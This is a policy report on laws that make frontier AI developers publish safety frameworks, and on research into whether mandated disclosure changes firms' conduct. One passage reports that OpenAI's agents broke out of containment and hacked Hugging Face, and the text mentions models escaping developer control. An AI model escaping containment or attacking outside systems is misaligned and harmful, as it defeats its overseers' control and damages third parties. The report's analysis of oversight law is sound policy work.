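# Mandated disclosure research and what it implies for published frontier safety frameworks

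## What frontier safety frameworks are and which laws require their publication

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a major cyberattack without human direction, or escaping its developer's control. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. In January 2026, California began requiring the largest developers to publish them. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union covers many of the same companies through a code of practice.

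Lawmakers have long required disclosure in other fields. Statutes require listed companies to file annual reports, websites to post privacy notices and food makers to print nutrition labels. Researchers have studied for decades whether such duties change what firms do. Hardly any of that work concerns AI, so predicting what the new laws are likely to achieve requires reasoning from the older cases and asking how far they apply.

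### What a framework contains

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the developer names a dangerous capability in advance and promises particular safeguards if a model turns out to have it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that applied in spring 2025, included a typical example. If a model could significantly help a person with an ordinary undergraduate science background to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it, Anthropic had to put stronger protections in place before release. The protections covered misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Deciding whether a model meets such a condition takes considerable judgement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under those protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had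 crossed the threshold, although its tests had not shown that it had.

A framework sets out what a developer will do with its models in general. It differs from a system card, which the developer publishes with a particular model to report that model's test results and safeguards. Some developers have two frameworks. Anthropic, for example, has a voluntary safety policy and, since December 2025, a separate compliance framework, which it wrote to satisfy a statute.

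### From promise to legal duty

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also that May, sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would each publish one, though nobody could fine a company for breaking the promise.

California's first attempt at a law, the 2024 bill SB 1047, would have gone well beyond publication by requiring developers of the most powerful models to test them, submit to annual audits and keep the ability to shut them down, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. SB 53 took up their advice, and a California State Assembly analysis described it as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it in September 2025.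 In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature explained that it was making a voluntary practice mandatory because, although the major developers already published frameworks, not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

### The publication rules

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must post their frameworks conspicuously on their websites. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results in a published transparency report or in a system card that includes the same information.

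Under California's SB 53, a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the act does not define the phrase or require a list of changes. A company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Only the state's Attorney General may sue to enforce the act, and a court may impose at most $1 million per violation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation). That maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the act's revenue threshold.

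The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was rather different from the final one, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendments brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that the two laws match exactly on frameworks and transparency reports. The main new feature is an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services that receives developers' reports and can write rules, as described in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations, but only for the stated purpose of accepting federal incident-reporting rules in place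 of the state's own. According to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, the New York office shares enforcement with the Attorney General. The penalty figures, $1 million and then $3 million for later violations, come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. That source is weaker, since it names the wrong agency as the administrator of California's law, but Illinois has the same two figures.

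Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, is modelled substantially on the other two laws (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the framework requirement does not apply until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires, also becomes mandatory in January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit as the act's significant step beyond the other two laws. The act also requires yearly updates to the framework (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026) describes what state agencies will receive.

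The EU's AI Act places safety duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework and send it, unredacted, to the European Commission's AI Office. Each update must include a changelog describing how and why the text changed. The company does not have to publish the full framework, and must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

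| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework duty January 2028 | July 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue line | Large frontier developers | Signatories with a systemic-risk model; a summary only, where necessary |
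| What officials receive | Office of Emergency Services: summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days | Department of Financial Services: incident and safety reports | Emergency management agency: summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 72 hours, also to the Attorney General | AI Office: full framework and a report on each model |
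| Redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other law; company must explain them | On California's model | On California's model | None for the AI Office; public summary may omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| On revision | New text and justification within 30 days; yearly review | On California's model | On California's model; yearly update | Update and changelog to the AI Office within five business days |
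| Enforcer | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

### Models below the computing threshold

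Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train. This figure includes the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that SB 53 adds to the original training run, according to a clarification from Anthropic cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

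California's act applies some duties to the developer as a whole and others model by model. Training, or starting to train, a single model above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, so Anthropic must publish a framework if it has done so even once. The word "most" allows for that, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the company's largest models exceed the threshold. For a Claude model below the threshold, the act requires no transparency report or incident report, and the published framework need not cover it. If Anthropic publishes a system card for such a model, it does so voluntarily under California law. A developer that kept every model below the threshold would have no duties under the act, however capable those models were. The EU's presumption starts at a threshold ten times lower and would still cover many of them.

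Anthropic now wants the American computing threshold for frontier models lowered. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish favours 10^25. He says the present threshold left one serious incident outside the law, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, also reports that the state found the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. A lower computing threshold might not have been enough to cover it, because the act's definition of a critical safety incident also requires physical injury, catastrophic harm, or deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk. California's Department of Technology must advise by January 2027 on whether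 to change the definition of a frontier model.

### Mandated disclosure and its neighbours

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give others information, but not to reach any particular result. For example, a food maker that must print the salt content of its soup can still legally sell very salty soup.

Unlike mandated disclosure, a performance standard sets the result a firm must achieve. Examples are a limit on salt in food and a rule that no developer may release a model that fails a given test. Moses observes that California has no such rule for AI. Under licensing, a firm needs an official's permission before it acts, as a drug company does before it sells a new medicine. Confidential reporting is the most similar to disclosure and the easiest to confuse with it. The firm hands over information, but only officials see it, so customers, investors and journalists cannot act on it.

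Real statutes combine mandated disclosure with other requirements. SB 53's frameworks and transparency reports are mandated disclosure, while its summaries of risks from internal use are confidential reports, exempt from public-records requests. The act also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which goes beyond disclosure. The European code relies mostly on confidential reporting, although people discuss it alongside the American laws.

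In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards. The state would also have the power to order a dangerous model shut down and to cap AI that designs its own successors. These proposals are not yet law. SB 53 currently relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, partly to inform future legislation, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). A disclosure law could give legislators that evidence without changing any company's conduct.

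### How researchers tell whether a disclosure law worked

The harder test is whether the law changes what a firm does, such as its emissions or its recipes, rather than what it says or its share price. Economists call these changes in conduct real effects. A longer framework is not a real effect, but delaying a release because a safeguard is not ready would be one if the company would not have delayed it without the law.

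That last condition is the difficulty, since nobody observes the same firm with and without the law. The usual way round it is difference-in-differences, a comparison of the change in firms a rule covers with the change over the same period in firms it does not cover. Suppose a law makes large factories publish their emissions and exempts small ones. Over the next two years average emissions at the covered firms fall from 100 to 85. It would be tempting to credit the law with the whole 15. But emissions at the uncovered firms fell too, from 100 to 95, presumably because cleaner equipment got cheaper for everybody. The estimate subtracts that common decline:

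(100 − 85) − (100 − 95) = 15 − 5 = 10

The method assumes that, without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. This assumption is called parallel trends. Researchers cannot prove it, but they can check the years before the law. If large factories were already cutting 10 points more than small ones in each two-year period, the law probably did nothing. A second event that affects only the covered group, such as a tax on large factories in the same year, would also bias the estimate.

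Other problems tend to hide an effect. Covered firms may act early because they expect the law. If they had already cut from 100 to 92 by the day it took effect, the fall measured from that day is 7, and subtracting the uncovered firms' improvement of 5 leaves an estimated effect of only 2. Uncovered firms may also copy their covered rivals. If 3 of their 5 points of improvement came from imitation, the common decline was only 2 and the law's true effect on covered firms was 13. Where firms measured nothing until the law made them publish it, there is no earlier figure to compare with.

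Frontier AI has nearly all of these problems. The laws cover a handful of companies, the uncovered ones are smaller or less advanced, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first frameworks at least two years before any statute required it. European duties arrived within months of Californian ones. There is no agreed yearly measure of catastrophic risk to use as an outcome, as emissions were used for the factories. A credible difference-in-differences study of SB 53 may never be possible, which is why this report has to rely so heavily on evidence from food, finance and pollution.

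## The case that mandated disclosure fails

The fullest case against mandated disclosure is *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They collected several hundred disclosure statutes from three US states and surveyed the research on whether mandated disclosure works. They accept that information often helps people, but they criticize the practice of lawmakers deciding what a person needs to know before a complicated choice, such as taking out a mortgage or agreeing to surgery, and making the lender or doctor supply it in a standard form.

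Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that mandated disclosure nearly always fails, because it succeeds only if lawmakers, firms and readers all get through a long series of difficult steps. A long series can often fail even when each step usually goes well. If six independent steps each went well 70 percent of the time, all six would go well only about 12 percent of the time (0.7^6 ≈ 0.12). These numbers are illustrative, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider offer none of their own. A critic of the argument has to show either that the steps go better than they think or that disclosure can work with some of the steps missing.

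### Why lawmakers choose disclosure

Legislators tend to act after a scandal, and mandating disclosure is attractive because it costs the treasury almost nothing and the expense seems to fall on the firm that caused the trouble. It also leaves prices and products alone, which suits both believers in free markets and people who care about personal autonomy. The US Senate voted 92 to 0 for the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state their interest rates and fees. Firms rarely resist hard, since the alternative may be a stricter rule.

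Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that failure seldom discredits mandated disclosure. Lawmakers add requirements after each new scandal and almost never remove any. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, American mortgage lenders already had to make many disclosures, and borrowers still took out ruinous loans. Many reformers responded by proposing better disclosures.

Disclosure may still work, since a cheap and popular policy can also be a good one. But a 92–0 vote is poor evidence that anyone checked whether it works.

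### What firms do with the duty

Even a firm that is willing to disclose has to work out what to include. A doctor must tell patients about the risks that a reasonable person would think significant, but the side effects of aspirin alone range from heartburn to a ruptured stomach wall. More detailed rules can be hard to follow. The Federal Reserve's regulation under the Truth in Lending Act grew so intricate that, according to a legal scholar whom Ben-Shahar and Schneider quote, the Fed's own guidance pamphlets did not comply with it. A firm that fears punishment for omitting something will therefore include everything.

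A reluctant firm can meet a disclosure rule's literal requirements while choosing its words carefully. When American health plans had to disclose how they paid doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might worsen treatment. They more often described the payments as rewards for good care. European law required drug makers to enclose a leaflet covering every adverse effect in terms patients could understand, but researchers found that 40 percent of the leaflets they examined gave no idea how likely any of the effects were.

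The Clery Act, which makes about 6,600 American colleges publish yearly crime figures, shows several of these problems together. Colleges report totals instead of rates, so a large campus looks worse than a small one with the same crime rate. A college that encourages students to report assaults also looks more dangerous than one that does not. An expert who audits the figures said that no campus she had visited complied completely. Another observer found dormitory bins full of the printed reports on the day they arrived.

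### Why readers make little use of the text

In the last steps, the reader must find the disclosure, understand it and use it to choose. Ben-Shahar and Schneider report a survey in which fewer than 1 percent of patients knew the published rating of their hospital or surgeon. American financial firms wrote their privacy notices at the reading level of a third- or fourth-year university student. When a group of women with above-average literacy took a three-question test of simple arithmetic about chance, 30 percent got every answer wrong and only 16 percent got all three right. Many people would also rather not decide. Patients in one study scored 80 out of 100 for wanting information about their treatment, but only 33 for wanting to make the decision themselves.

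The quantity of information makes all of this harder. One problem is overload, when a single disclosure contains more than a reader can take in. Police in the United States must tell suspects their rights before questioning them. These warnings average 96 words, but a psychologist who studied them put the limit of what people can process at fewer than 75. Lawmakers cannot easily shorten disclosures, because somebody might need any sentence they cut.

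The other problem is accumulation, where each disclosure is manageable but there are too many of them. Good design can cure overload but not accumulation. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book he wrote with Schneider, gives a mortgage example. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a better loan form, which tested well, but it is just one of at least 50 forms, often totaling more than a hundred pages, that a borrower receives when completing a purchase. No single agency can reduce the total. Ben-Shahar compares attention to a common pasture, because every lawmaker who adds a disclosure uses up a little of it and none of them bears the loss.

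### The evidence from privacy notices

McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, worked out what accumulation would cost a conscientious internet user. They took the policies of 75 popular websites and found a median length of 2,514 words, or about ten minutes at an ordinary reading speed. They estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each policy once would take:

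1,462 × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

McDonald and Cranor estimated that reading every privacy policy in full would take a person about 40 minutes a day, with a range of 181 to 304 hours a year. They also gave 212 people one of six policies and timed how long they took to find a basic fact in it. On that basis, skimming every policy would still take 154 hours a year. They valued the time the whole country would spend on full reading at $781 billion, when all online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion.

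McDonald and Cranor modeled the time and money that reading privacy policies would take, and the dollar figure is their least certain result. About four-fifths of it comes from reading at work, which they valued at twice the average wage. Nobody had measured how many sites people visit in a year, so they also had to scale up from weekly and monthly counts. But the argument doesn't depend on a precise estimate. If the true time were a quarter of theirs, reading would still take about 60 hours a year, and hardly anyone would spend that long on privacy policies.

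Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2009; final version 2014). Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

That number matters because a theory had long reassured lawyers and economists that an informed minority of buyers could protect the rest. If enough careful shoppers would walk away from a bad contract, and the seller can't tell them apart from everybody else, the seller has to offer decent terms to all. In a numerical example given with the theory, a third of buyers had to be informed about prices for this to work. In their working paper, Bakos and colleagues calculated that a software seller would do better to lose every customer who read the licence than to offer even the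 single extra benefit of maintenance and support. They thought this would probably hold even with ten to a hundred times as many readers, but cautioned that a seller might still treat customers well to protect its reputation.

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 students to join it. A quick-join option let students skip the privacy policy, and 74 percent chose it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that should have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, though they needed at least 15 minutes. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child, and most participants agreed. The students may have had little reason to read closely because they were trying out a website for someone else, but the software shoppers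 were spending their own money and hardly looked at the terms either.

Reading rates vary with the setting. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019), a British research company, cites estimates that range from under 1 percent to roughly 20 percent for the share of people who open such documents. Making a document easier to notice seems to help little. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) found that displaying a software licence more prominently barely changed how many shoppers read it.

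*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) found that the obvious remedy, shorter and clearer notices, had little or no effect on what people understood or how much they revealed. The
study used a survey about risky sexual behaviour, a subject on which people have good reason to care who sees their answers. Each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice, ranging from one that followed all the recommended techniques to one that followed none, while a control group saw a blank screen (University of Chicago Law School, *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*). The notice said that the researchers would sell respondents' data and pass it to insurance companies, yet people were as content with it as the control group was with the blank screen. Because Ben-Shahar had already predicted this result in print, he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper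 before collecting the data, so that colleagues could judge the design without knowing the result.

Two other Chicago researchers, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler, found that disclosure can fail even when people read it. They showed 1,441 Americans either vague or explicit extracts from Google's and Facebook's privacy policies. Participants appeared to read the extracts closely, but the wording made no measurable difference to what they thought they had agreed to. Many assumed they had authorised practices they found highly intrusive.

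The evidence on simplification is not wholly negative, since the Behavioural Insights Team cites earlier research in which better presentation improved comprehension. Ben-Shahar has also overstated the evidence. In written testimony to Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) said his research showed that simplified privacy notices would not change the behaviour of consumers or the companies collecting their data, but his experiment with Chilton measured only survey respondents and offers no evidence about companies.

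### From unread notices to failed laws

The critics mostly accept that people don't read disclosures, but they dispute that this shows the law has failed. The best short versions of their replies are in *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), The Regulatory Review's series of seven essays on the book.

An essay in The Regulatory Review argues that the case against mandated disclosure rests on an unstated assumption that disclosure works only when consumers use the information. It gives several cases in which firms changed anyway. After the US health programme Medicare published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at poorly rated centres, although the ratings did not affect patient numbers. Large water utilities cut their violations of water-quality rules by 30 to 44 percent once they had to report contaminants, even though their customers could hardly switch suppliers.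 Managers may have feared embarrassment, or measuring the problem may have made it hard to ignore.

These cases give serious reason to question the word "failure", but the essay reports other people's results without their methods, and some need more checking than others. A dialysis centre rated badly after an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year whether or not anybody publishes the rating. Chance alone is less likely to explain a fall across large water utilities as a group.

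Another contributor to The Regulatory Review objects that the book conflates disclosures that governments require, such as reports of earnings or greenhouse gas emissions, with terms that companies write to protect themselves, such as Apple's long iTunes terms. The objection applies with some force to the privacy studies, because a software licence is a private contract and most American privacy policies in McDonald and Cranor's time were voluntary, although they became enforceable promises once published. The studies are good evidence about reading but much weaker evidence about what happens when a statute fixes the content.

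Ben-Shahar and Schneider allow some exceptions. They accept that the hygiene grades Los Angeles County makes restaurants display in their windows seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to clean up. But they doubt that many subjects can be reduced to a single letter, or that lawmakers will leave a simple disclosure alone. In *TMI?*, a review of their book, Bubb (2015) concludes that their argument succeeds against disclosures meant to help people deliberate carefully, but not against those meant to push behaviour in a particular direction through a quick impression. Bubb would drop the general presumption against disclosure and test each mandate separately, which seems right given how differently the restaurant grades and the mortgage forms turned out.

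### Whether disclosure displaces better rules

The most serious criticism is that a useless disclosure law can do harm. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that legislators who pass one will consider the problem solved and avoid the harder work of finding a rule that would help. Such a law may also weaken existing protections. American courts can refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term if the seller hid it, but a seller who handed over the required form can say they hid nothing. The legal scholar Richard Craswell, whom they cite, points out that a required notice can also distract from more important information.

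A third contributor to The Regulatory Review thinks this misses the underlying problem, which is that American law allows firms to do far too much to their customers. On this view, disclosure is a "fig leaf for not regulating". The essay describes a sales trick in which a dealer hands over a car before the loan is final, then comes back with a worse loan after the buyer has traded in the old car. A law against the practice would help that buyer, while a clearer form would do little.

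Both sides agree that disclosure is a poor substitute for a rule that works. They disagree about what the legislature would have done without it. If the legislature would have passed a stronger law, disclosure displaced that law. If it would have passed nothing, abolishing the disclosure law would leave customers no better protected. Ben-Shahar and Schneider infer displacement from legislators' incentives, which makes it plausible but doesn't show how often it happens.

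### The argument applied to SB 53

*California's Disclosure Gambit*, a January 2026 essay from Stanford Law School, makes a version of this case against California's SB 53. It mainly objects that the law requires developers to describe what they do about catastrophic risk but not to prove that it works. The law does not define an adequate risk assessment or name any test that a model must pass. It also does not directly stop a developer from releasing a model that fails the developer's own evaluations, though a developer that promised in its framework not to release such a model would have to comply with that promise. The vetoed SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases. The essay attributes the difference to politics and suggests that disclosure may have been all that legislators could get.

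Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection depends on people failing to read disclosures, but a disclosure can also leave a careful reader uninformed. Suppose a framework says that only a small group of staff can reach a model's weights. A security expert could study every word and still not know whether a determined thief would get in. The assessment results that SB 53 makes developers summarise may not settle the question either, because each developer chooses its own assessment.

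The essay's historical evidence is weaker. The essay cites the 2008 crash, which financial disclosure did not prevent, and obesity, which nutrition labels have not solved. Neither example shows that disclosure failed, because a label could cut obesity by a tenth and still not solve it.

California's experience fits the symptom theory better than the displacement theory. The governor vetoed the stronger bill a year before SB 53 became law, so SB 53 itself can't have displaced it, though the prospect of a milder law may have made the veto easier. Since then, Illinois has added yearly audits, and the California governor's office has proposed binding safety standards. Politicians would be unlikely to keep pursuing new requirements if they thought the problem was solved.

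### Which premises survive among specialist readers

A handful of companies write frontier safety frameworks, and the people most likely to read them are safety researchers, officials and specialist journalists. This is a very different audience from that of privacy notices.

The accumulation of disclosures is almost no problem for specialists who read safety frameworks. If all sixteen companies that made the Seoul promise wrote frameworks of 20,000 words, reading them all would take about 21 hours at the speed McDonald and Cranor assumed, compared with the 244 hours a year they estimated for privacy policies. System cards would add to that, but reading them is part of a specialist's job. The evidence on poor literacy and reluctance to decide also has little bearing on these readers.

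Overload is also less of a problem for specialists, since Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves say that experts cope with a lot of information by recognising patterns from many earlier cases. But a doctor has seen how thousands of treatments turned out, whereas companies have published frameworks only since 2023, and nobody has yet seen which of them would prevent a catastrophe. Specialists can compare frameworks and notice what is missing, but they have much less basis for judging whether the promised safeguards are enough.

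Ben-Shahar and Schneider gave several reasons to doubt that disclosure mandates can rely on specialists to read on everyone's behalf. Firms would satisfy such readers without a mandate. Watchdogs learn more from testing products than from reading disclosures. And a firm can offer better terms to the few customers who read while keeping the bad terms for everyone else.

These objections are weaker for frontier AI. The leading developers did publish frameworks before any statute required it, which fits the argument that companies will disclose without a mandate, but the California Legislature found the results inconsistent and incomplete. A watchdog can test a released chatbot like any other consumer product, but those tests won't show how a company guards its model weights or what it does with models it keeps for internal use. And any steps a developer takes to prevent an engineered pandemic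 also protect people who never read its disclosures.

The premises about firms apply almost unchanged to developers, who choose their own tests and wording and have the same motives as the health plans to describe their arrangements favorably. The perverse incentive in the campus crime figures also applies, because a company that searches hard for dangerous capabilities will find more of them and may look more reckless than a rival that barely searched. An expert might not be misled, but only if both companies report how hard they searched. Stanford Law School's objection still applies in full.

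Specialist readers also usually have less direct power over developers than careful shoppers have over sellers, which counts against the new laws. The informed minority of shoppers was supposed to discipline sellers by buying elsewhere. A safety researcher who finds a flaw in a framework usually has no purchase to withhold, and can change what the developer does only by persuading someone with influence over the company.

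## The case that disclosure works when readers can act on it

Some supporters of mandated disclosure agree that it often fails. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen disclosure policies from the United States and elsewhere and concluded that such policies are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive. The information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who received it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would largely abandon mandated disclosure, but Fung and colleagues asked what makes it succeed. Their answer addresses the reader who understands a disclosure but has no influence over the firm.

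Under targeted transparency, a government makes companies or agencies publish particular facts in a standard format to reduce a specific risk or improve a service. This differs from freedom-of-information law, which opens up government records as an end in itself. The frontier AI laws address a specific risk but lack a standard format for results, because each developer chooses its own tests.

### The action cycle, link by link

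Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, describe disclosure as an action cycle. A firm publishes information, readers understand it and use it to make a choice, and the firm notices the change in their choices and responds by reducing the risk. For example, a buyer sees from the fuel-economy labels on new American cars that one car burns less fuel than another, and chooses it. The maker of the less efficient car loses sales, works out why and makes its next model more efficient.

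Any of these steps can fail. Politics shapes disclosure rules as it shapes other rules, and lawmakers may settle for information that is incomplete, badly presented or late. Readers may then ignore the information or misjudge it. For example, people tend to worry too much about flying, where they have no control, and too little about cycling, where they feel in control. Good design can help. The version of the fuel label that American regulators adopted in 2011 gives the information in several forms, based on how buyers think about fuel, and shows how the car compares with others.

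A reader who understands the information still needs an alternative. A patient with only one hospital nearby can do little with its safety rating. The firm also has to understand why its customers' behavior has changed. If a new label, a price rise and a rival's new model all arrive in the same month, managers may not know which one drove customers away.

Finally, the firm has to respond in the way lawmakers wanted. Hospitals that must publish some measures of patient safety but not others may let the unpublished risks grow, or discourage the sickest patients from coming. Some firms respond before readers do. According to an essay in The Regulatory Review, when a 1986 law required factories to report toxic pollution, some large companies promised cuts of as much as 90 percent before the first reports came out.

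Intermediaries can help when people struggle to interpret disclosed information or act on it. Private organisations rank schools and environmental groups rank polluters, so other people don't have to study the raw figures. Intermediaries can also put political pressure on a firm whose customers cannot leave. Weil and colleagues warn, though, that an intermediary's aims may differ from those of the people it claims to represent.

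Disclosure is therefore most likely to work when the information fits a decision readers already have to make, when those readers have some power over the firm, and when the firm can see how they reacted. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct at Harvard, says the information must become part of how both readers and firms routinely make decisions. A document is unlikely to become part of that routine if readers have to look for it when no decision depends on it.

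Weil and colleagues also advise against mandated disclosure when there is no agreed measure of the problem, when nobody can explain the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency can't oversee the system. They prefer a ban where firms or customers would respond unevenly and leave the public exposed to an unacceptable hazard, such as mercury in food. Disclosure is a poor fit for frontier AI by these criteria, because there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk and a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe even if the others behaved well.

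### Why firms might disclose without a mandate

Some economists doubt that governments need to require disclosure, because good firms have a reason to volunteer it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981.

Suppose that the quality of firms' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that buyers pay whatever they expect a product to be worth, and that any firm can prove its quality for free. If every firm stays silent, buyers assume the average, 50, so every firm above 50 gains by proving its quality. The firms still silent then lie between 0 and 50, so buyers expect only 25 from them, and those above 25 disclose too. This continues until every firm except the worst has disclosed. Buyers can therefore learn every firm's quality without a disclosure law, because they take silence as a sign of low quality.

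The result changes if disclosure is expensive. Say that proof costs an amount c, and that t is the quality at which a firm is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Disclosing leaves that firm with t − c. Silence earns it the average of the silent firms, t/2. So:

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

If proof costs 10, every firm worth less than 20 stays silent, and if it costs 30, every firm worth less than 60 does. A mandate would make those firms disclose, but it would not lower the cost of proof.

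Unravelling also fails when buyers cannot check what a firm tells them. Every firm can then claim to be a 100, so buyers sensibly ignore the claims. A mandate alone does not solve this, because buyers still can't check the statements it requires. The law also has to punish false statements or have someone verify them.

Weil and colleagues add that buyers often know too little about the normal range of quality to compare firms, and that they care about several things at once. A car buyer thinking about price and fuel economy may not notice that the brochure leaves out safety.

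A policy in Maricopa County, Arizona, suggests that these obstacles matter even when disclosure is easy. From 2011 the county let each restaurant choose whether to publish its hygiene grade. According to The Regulatory Review, only 57.6 percent of inspections resulted in a published grade, and 48 percent of the restaurants that did not publish had earned an A. Under the unravelling argument, those restaurants should have been the first to publish. Inspection reports were already online, so anyone could have checked the grades. Most likely, diners did not treat a missing grade as a bad sign, so restaurants had little reason to post one. Violations per inspection fell only slightly, whereas restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County changed a great deal after most of its cities made grades compulsory, though The Regulatory Review cautions against comparing two places at different times.

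Thorough testing is expensive for frontier developers, and publishing the results can help rivals or attackers. Outsiders also cannot repeat most of the tests or inspect the security around a model's weights. Economic theory therefore gives little reason to expect developers to disclose everything voluntarily, and it suggests that a mandate will add most where someone can check what they disclose.

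### Mine safety and the effect of new readers

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine had received more than 600 safety citations in the previous 18 months. A senator from the state responded by adding a disclosure rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform bill then before Congress, according to Columbia University's State of the Planet. Under the rule, as described in the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), companies that operate mines and are registered with the SEC, the US securities regulator, must list their safety violations, legal actions and deaths in their periodic financial reports. They must also file a separate notice, called an 8-K, when they receive certain serious orders from mine inspectors.

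All of these safety records were already on a government website, so the rule gave the public no new facts and only put existing ones where investors would see them. This let Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, separate the effect of reaching new readers from the effect of releasing new information. They compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners did not have to file. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, reports 151 registered owners.

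Safety improved at the covered mines relative to the others. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the university where three of the researchers worked, reports about 11 percent fewer citations and 13 percent fewer injuries. The improvement came with a 0.9 percent fall in productivity. The estimates varied slightly between versions of the research. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues gave about 11 percent for both citations and injuries in a conference abstract, and another version, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, gave about 10 percent.

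The researchers think investors caused the change. When a company filed an 8-K reporting an imminent danger order, which signals a particularly serious breach, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the government website. The median share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse when the company filed an 8-K. Chicago Booth quotes the researchers calling SEC filings "effectively the billboards of the financial community".

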